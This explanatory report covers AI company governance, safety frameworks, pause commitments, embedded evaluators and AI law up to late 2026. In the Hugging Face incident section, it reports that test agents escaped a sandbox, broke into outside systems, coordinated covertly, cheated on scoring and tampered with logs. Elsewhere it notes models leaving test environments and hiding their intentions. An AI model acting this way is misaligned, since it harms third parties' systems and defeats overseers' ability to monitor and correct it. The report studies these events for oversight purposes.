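Years before the flotation, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, but not how large. If the threshold was low, the trust could act only as long as shareholders didn't object.

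In October 2026, loops read the charter then in force and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes of stock. Loops concluded that any means of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The prospectus later that month raised the question of what insiders, rather than investors, could do. In it, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove most directors, which allows for exceptions. Mowshowitz concludes from his reading that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees would presumably do so through their Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Outside shareholders cannot overrule the trust by themselves,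 because the founders have more votes.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against investors but less well against the people who run Anthropic. It could help founders who want to be careful when investors object. It would be weakest if the founders and staff wanted to press ahead and only the trustees wanted to stop. OpenAI's board faced a similar alliance of leaders and employees in 2023, but its employees had to threaten to resign, while Anthropic's could vote.

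The trust's right to choose most of the board gives it a majority only if it fills its seats. One of its four seats fell empty in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to loops. For about five months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie.

The trust also has smaller ties to management. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt. Anthropic used the exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, to the committee.

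### Founder control at Meta, Google and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. If he owns a fraction x of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, his part of the vote is

10x ÷ (10x + 1 − x)

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, and he keeps a majority as long as he owns more than about 9% of the shares. Meta has no trust or foundation that could appoint directors against his wishes. Anthropic's founders have no such minimum shareholding, because their control does not depend on how much stock they own.

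Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has similar shares. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. It had given up that status by May 2024, when he was already accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Since February 2026 xAI has been part of SpaceX, where Musk controls most of the votes. A company can evidently adopt a public purpose and then easily drop it if one person has enough votes.

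### A delay that costs billions

Suppose an AI company's board learns that the company's next model may be able to hide its aims from testers. The directors want to delay the release for six months, which would cost several billion dollars in lost sales. Who could stop them?

**At Anthropic**, the delay needs four votes out of seven, so the trust's appointees could pass it even if the founders' three directors objected. Public shareholders could not remove anyone. They could sue, but the law on public benefit corporations protects this kind of decision. Amazon and Google have no votes, but contracts with suppliers could create financial pressure against a delay. AMD, for example, has agreed to buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic installs AMD's chips, and a slower programme could postpone that money.

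Anthropic could probably afford a six-month delay. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, or roughly $35 billion in six months if the payments are even. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and it could still sell its existing models during the delay.

The real threat to the delay would come from inside the company. Each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion at the price Zinner gives, so a 10% fall would cost each of them $2.1 billion on paper, or about $430 million after giving away the 80% they have pledged. If the founders and staff opposed the delay strongly enough, they could leave or try to overrule the trust in the way Mowshowitz describes.

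At OpenAI, the safety committee could hold back a release without the company board's approval, and the foundation could replace directors who resisted. Investors would have a weak case in court because the attorneys general made it a condition that only the mission counts. But the committee's power covers releases, while Altman and his researchers would still run the company day to day, and the staff could again threaten to leave. The delay would also cost the foundation $2.6 billion for every $10 billion it took off the company's value, money the foundation could have spent on medical research.

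At Meta, Zuckerberg could stop the delay by himself. He could replace the directors if they voted for it against his wishes, and nobody could prevent it if he agreed. He has already withstood pressure from investors, many of whom complained while Meta lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality and related products in about five years. A founder with that much power can be the best protection for a costly safety decision or the only obstacle to one, and outsiders cannot change which he is. Whether anyone should have such power over AI is a separate question of legitimacy.

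Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was only a partial test of who controls the company. Investors did not prevent it, but Dario Amodei announced the decision himself, so the trust did not have to overrule management. No such conflict between the two has become public.

### Whether ownership changes conduct

Denmark is the best place to look for evidence, because charitable foundations control some of its largest companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. In a 2018 paper, Steen Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies, which suggests they plan further ahead. But founders who leave a company to a foundation may already have been cautious, so foundation ownership may not be the cause of these differences.

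Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned firms had better financial results where the foundation kept some distance from the company, for example by having different people on the two boards. A separate board can judge the managers more impartially. By that measure OpenAI looks poorly designed, since most of the foundation's directors are also directors of the company.

An owner can be patient without being cautious. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk wanted faster change after sales of the company's weight-loss drugs disappointed. It clashed with the board in October 2025, and the chairman and six other directors left. The foundation showed that a charitable owner can use its control rights decisively, but it used them to make the company more competitive.

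Allowing directors to consider people other than shareholders seems to change little when nobody can make them do it. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than 100 large private equity buyouts in American states that let directors take employees and communities into account. The directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders and often secured benefits for executives, but rarely obtained any protection for workers. A public benefit corporation's directors are required to consider other people, not just allowed to. But workers have no vote there either, so the study gives reason to doubt that such duties will be effective without control rights to enforce them.

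Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained in 2017 how a company can drift towards profit even if its owners would rather it did not, which they called amoral drift. For example, a company might have 1,000 shareholders, each with one share worth $100. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to release a model that the company has held back. Each shareholder would give up $20 to keep the model off the market, so all of them would be better off if the bid failed. But one person who refuses to sell loses $10 and almost certainly doesn't change the outcome, so everyone sells.

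A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic leave them open to the same drift. Anthropic's Class F share blocks the most direct route to that drift, because nobody can buy control of the company unless the founders agree to give it up. The company still faces pressure from employees with valuable shares and from its need for enormous amounts of money for chips.

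Investors seem willing to accept companies they can't control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public purpose might lead some of them to discount its stock, but the public offering raised about $81 billion. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, technology companies whose shares carry unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. The most likely explanation is that founders of the most promising companies can demand more control. The figures weaken the argument that a founder must give up control to raise money, though they don't measure safety.

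### The argument over discretion

Critics think these structures mostly require the public to trust a few people. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had also seen nothing in the prospectus that makes clear who has the final word on releasing a dangerous model.

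Defenders answer that the structure is meant to allow discretion. Nobody could have written rules in 2021 for the agents of 2026, so someone has to use judgement, and it should be someone who doesn't profit from deciding wrongly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for keeping the trustees financially independent. The trust is meant to matter at a few key moments, when a decision's effects would reach far beyond the company. An ordinary company's board has almost as much discretion, and only shareholders can replace it.

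The defenders are right that a strict rule could easily be the wrong one, and the trust is probably better than nothing. But their argument supports independent judgement, and much of the judgement at these companies is not independent. The chief executive decides on most releases, the founders choose three of Anthropic's directors, and the staff can make any decision unworkable. The companies could also keep their discretion while disclosing more about how they use it. Anthropic could publish how each trustee votes on directors, and OpenAI could report every time its safety committee considers halting a release, without revealing anything about their models.

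Boards can also limit their own discretion by stating, before money is at stake, which test results would make them delay a model. This is easier to do when no particular model is waiting for release. The safety frameworks that developers have published since 2023 are based on this idea of committing in advance.

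## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

Deciding in advance how to respond to a danger helps only if a company can tell when that danger has arrived. A safety framework therefore links each danger to a test, and each test result to an action the company must take. Developers have rewritten these frameworks several times since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both faced the downsides of following them.

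### From a danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical of the kind. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI names a danger. It tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development.
2. It sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical.
3. It tests new models against the thresholds.
4. It ties the result to safeguards. OpenAI will not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model it must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

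OpenAI has to stop work only if its safeguards are not ready. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to use, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

A model called Astra went through all four steps in 2026. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if, given the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August the company decided Astra might meet this definition and began monitoring all use of the model that involved tools. After more tests, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. This was OpenAI's first Critical rating. The company strengthened its safeguards in response and went ahead with the model.

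Every step leaves room for judgement. Testers can underestimate what a model can do if they give it poor tools or too little time, and OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number.

### What makes a promise credible

A company's promise is a credible commitment if the company will still have reason to keep it when doing so is otherwise against its interests. That depends on what the company would lose by breaking the promise, whether anyone would notice, and whether someone outside the company decides what counts as a breach.

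Suppose keeping a promise would delay a company and cost it $6 billion in sales. If outsiders catch the company breaking the promise, it will lose $20 billion as customers and staff leave. The company has reason to keep the promise only if the chance of getting caught is at least 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, because below that, breaking it costs less on average. An embedded evaluator strengthens the promise by raising the chance of getting caught, while vague wording weakens it because nobody can prove a breach.

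But the company can also rewrite the promise openly. If doing so costs it $2 billion in lost reputation, it will rewrite the promise rather than accept a $6 billion delay, however good the monitoring is. The promise holds only if keeping it costs the company less than rewriting it. If each week of delay costs $500 million, the company will accept a three-week delay, which costs $1.5 billion, but not a five-week delay, which costs $2.5 billion.

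### What happened to the promises to stop

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies similarly promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

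Anthropic applied its policy when the burden was moderate. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards of level 3. But Anthropic had already written in a note to the policy's 2024 version that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

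On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. They explain that the old version set out the safeguards Anthropic needed at each capability level to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself, which is mainly to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, with some outside review. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

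Anthropic denies that it gave in to market pressure, but it told Business Insider that its policy change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company has replaced hard barriers with arguments that it finds reasonable. He still credits the company with retreating openly, which he considers much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release.

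A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had updated its framework to allow itself to loosen its own limits. It said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

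This is reasonable for a single company, because restricting its own version of a dangerous tool prevents less harm once the tool is available elsewhere. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the most careless one.

### Scores for keeping promises

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues measured how well sixteen companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 on. They broke each commitment into specific actions and gave companies credit for those they found public evidence of. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

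A company with excellent security for its weights also gets a zero here if it publishes nothing about that security, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct. The result is still relevant to the commitments, because a promise that nobody can check has a low p.

The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's campaign group, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts judged eight developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

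The institute wants limits on AI development, so it has a reason to prefer low grades, though the experts were the ones who assigned the grades. A bigger weakness is that reviewers can only grade a policy as it stands. Anthropic received the top grade less than three months before it dropped its promise to pause.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Without being told to, the agents got out and broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

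OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack for days on an unauthorised message board. In a summary the next day, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200, each supposedly working alone. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs.

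OpenAI's framework was of little use here because most of its rules apply shortly before a release, and this was an internal test. OpenAI also admits that it had not monitored all the training and testing in which models used tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Testing at that point could not have caught the incident. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that some models can tell when they are being tested.

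### Which event led to which pause

OpenAI made four separate decisions to stop something in the three months after the break-in, and news reports sometimes ran them together.

| When | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in its research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | The incident, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
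| 20 September to 1 October | A research agent reached an outside chatbot | Training and testing of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

In August it also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried out safeguards on smaller ones.

OpenAI traces the September pause to an agent that got online during training, though Beaumont linked it to the agents that had entered government websites. On 20 September, the agent in training found a gap in the network filter around it and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after its first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged the alert three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The training run should then have stopped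 automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely security breach was false. In the rule's first known test, monitoring detected the problem, but the company took about five times that long to act.

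The pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI said it would never resume training that model. It described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has got online anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt any research job from a central system, which OpenAI describes in *Control Room*, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds. Output also stops if the central system fails.

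The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt, so a stop that fast would not have helped when staff took two hours to decide. The automatic stop matters more, if it works this time. It is reassuring that OpenAI has had its strongest models attack the new barriers, but less reassuring that they found so many weaknesses. Those described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* include ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

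OpenAI now also wants written evidence that a training run is safe before the run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea of a safety case from aviation and nuclear power, where an operator must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because under a threshold, work continues until a test finds danger. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so for now it is promising guidelines.

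Much of this still depends on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Fortune (2026) notes that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who left after six days, an embedded evaluator stays and can in principle notice problems while a model is still in training.

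Since October 2026, six METR staff have worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Only METR gets this degree of access. SecureBio and Accenture also work for Anthropic as evaluators, on narrower terms.

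The first big test of the arrangement came within three weeks, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the subject of the threshold that the company had told investors it might soon meet. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a report on how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same. METR used its right to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contained, and METR's staff were themselves unsure how to interpret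 much of it.

In November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for a pilot. Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each assessor has a limited task. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Six people from Apollo Research have four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). They may tell the public about any limits on their work.

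Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay a report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He hopes it will lead to something better. The pilot's four months are long enough to study one generation of models but may be too short to see how OpenAI behaves when an assessor finds something that threatens a launch.

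Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, those supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to stop a practice, and the bank cannot remove them. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

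He is right about authority. But METR can tell the public what it concluded, while bank examiners' findings are confidential by law. Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners in 2012, when it lost more than $6 billion on London trades that they had failed to stop. METR's six people have to assess a technology that is changing much faster than banking.

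### When a promise becomes expensive

Supporters of self-regulation can now point to real sacrifices. OpenAI has twice stopped its most advanced training, though no law required it to. It wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and the company says it will not pass this on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also rebuilt part of its defences in eleven days, faster than any legislature works.

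However, both training pauses came after an accident that OpenAI's own rules had failed to prevent, in which its agents broke into another company. OpenAI then had reasons to stop that were unrelated to its published policy. It could face lawsuits, and members of Congress introduced a bill that same month to let the government shut down dangerous systems. Nobody can say how much of OpenAI's restraint was self-regulation rather than fear of regulation. Anthropic, which had no such accident, said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but by the end of November it had delayed its next model.

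Whether a company keeps a promise to pause seems to depend more on how long the pause could last than on how sincerely the company made the promise. OpenAI's pauses lasted fourteen and eleven days, and Anthropic planned for six weeks or a little more. Anthropic's old commitment had no time limit and could have kept the company from training new models for years while others sold theirs. Anthropic rewrote it before the commitment had stopped any training that the public knows of. Brief pauses are useful for repairing a known fault, but they would do little about a danger that takes years of research to control, and no frontier developer has yet kept a promise to pause for that long.

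OpenAI now describes how it meets its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. It can drop those practices whenever it chooses.

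## Law and government oversight

A developer can drop a voluntary safety rule as soon as the rule becomes inconvenient, but cannot repeal a law. A law can also bind the developer's rivals, which removes one of the main excuses for dropping the rule.

### How law changes a developer's choice

Lawmakers can make a company legally liable for the harm it causes, force it to disclose what it knows, or require it to get permission before it trains or releases a model. They can also put every competitor under the same duty, so that none loses customers by complying.

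A common duty can help even when all the companies would rather be careful. Suppose two companies can each test a new model thoroughly or rush it out, with these profits to the first company, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 8 | 0 |
| Rush | 10 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies rush and earn 3 each. If a regulator catches half the companies that rush and fines them $8 billion each, the expected fine is $4 billion. Rushing is then worth only 6 if the rival tests and −1 if the rival rushes. Testing is now the better choice in both cases, so both companies test and earn 8 each, and neither pays a fine.

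The expected fine has to be more than $3 billion for this to work. If it is between $2 billion and $3 billion, each company will test only if it trusts the other to test too. If it is below $2 billion, both will still rush.

The example also shows why an AI executive might ask for regulation instead of slowing down alone. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, responded with a common complaint, telling him to go ahead and "stop pretending" that he needed anyone's permission (Saunders, 2026, in *AIPolitics 29*). Anthropic could slow down by itself, but in the table, a company that tests while its rival rushes earns nothing, and a fine on both would leave it better off.

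### What liability can and cannot do

American courts already make companies pay for many injuries under tort law, usually when the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose extra testing costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 2%. The testing prevents $300 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs, so a court would probably find a company negligent for skipping it. A company that skips the testing therefore faces $500 million in expected damages, which gives it good reason to test.

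Aguirre wants strict liability for the most powerful systems, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was careful. Amodei prefers to keep the negligence standard. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Lawmakers often respond by requiring insurance, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability is necessary but not enough.

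Courts also take years to establish what counts as reasonable care. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, on the theory that its app was a defective product. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how careful the company should have been.

### California, New York and the European Union

As of December 2026, three laws set the main safety duties for frontier developers. Each uses the number of calculations that went into training a model to determine which developers or models its strictest rules cover.

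| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Strictest rules cover | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers | Models above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the weights |
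| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |

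SB 53 lets California enforce a company's own safety framework. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI keeps its stricter voluntary policy separate from its legal framework, which presumably limits how much of that policy California can enforce.

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A company that writes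 its own rules can word them vaguely enough to make a violation hard to prove.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition, cut the fines and made the text similar to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

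The European rules go further. All developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold must also meet the safety duties. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which neither American law allows.

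Enforcement in Europe has hardly had time to begin. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not the safety duties for general-purpose models.

A company with $60 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of $1.8 billion, or 1,800 times the Californian maximum for one violation. Neither fine would be large enough to make both companies test in the two-company example, but losing access to the European market might be. California's law probably works more through disclosure than through fines, because employees, journalists and people suing a company can use what the company publishes. But Anthropic, which supported the state laws, argued in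 its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on agreements. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary 30-day review of new models and encourages developers to give certain operators of critical infrastructure early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Three months later, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Without it, outsiders could not tell what the reviewers were looking for.

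On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). That day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

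The accord is two pages long, including the signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They will also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
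3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The wording about hacking was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The four layers also cover models in training, whereas most of OpenAI's own rules had applied only shortly before a release.

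Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and none of its four layers requires a company to stop work if a control fails. The auditors report to the company's board rather than to a regulator, and at Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace every member of that board. The accord may still have some indirect legal force, because a company that falsely advertised its compliance might be breaking existing laws against deceiving customers. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

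### What Congress could pass

The best-known proposals for a federal law range from requirements to test models to a ban on building the most powerful ones.

Amodei's five principles of November 2026 would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check that companies follow their own safety practices. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement, and developers could not train or deploy models too capable for their safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster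 was imminent.

Anthropic was circulating a weaker bill in Congress only weeks earlier. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would have needed no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, so a company's essays are not a reliable guide to the bills it will support.

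Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics at Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the new Congress.

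Suppose tests show that a model still in training could design a dangerous virus, and its safeguards are not ready. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would have to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent, which would be difficult before the model was released. Under Amodei's principles, an agency could halt the training until the safeguards were ready. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company would already have had to stop its advanced development. A ban would spare officials from judging whether safeguards are adequate, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent or as precursors.

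### The speed limit

Amodei's waiting period would limit how often AI can help build its own successor. If each significantly more capable model could not work on the next for 60 days, at most six generations a year could each help build the next. A 90-day wait would allow four, and Anthropic's own 14-day version would allow 26.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). He may lengthen the wait over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations would follow once recursive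 self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months.

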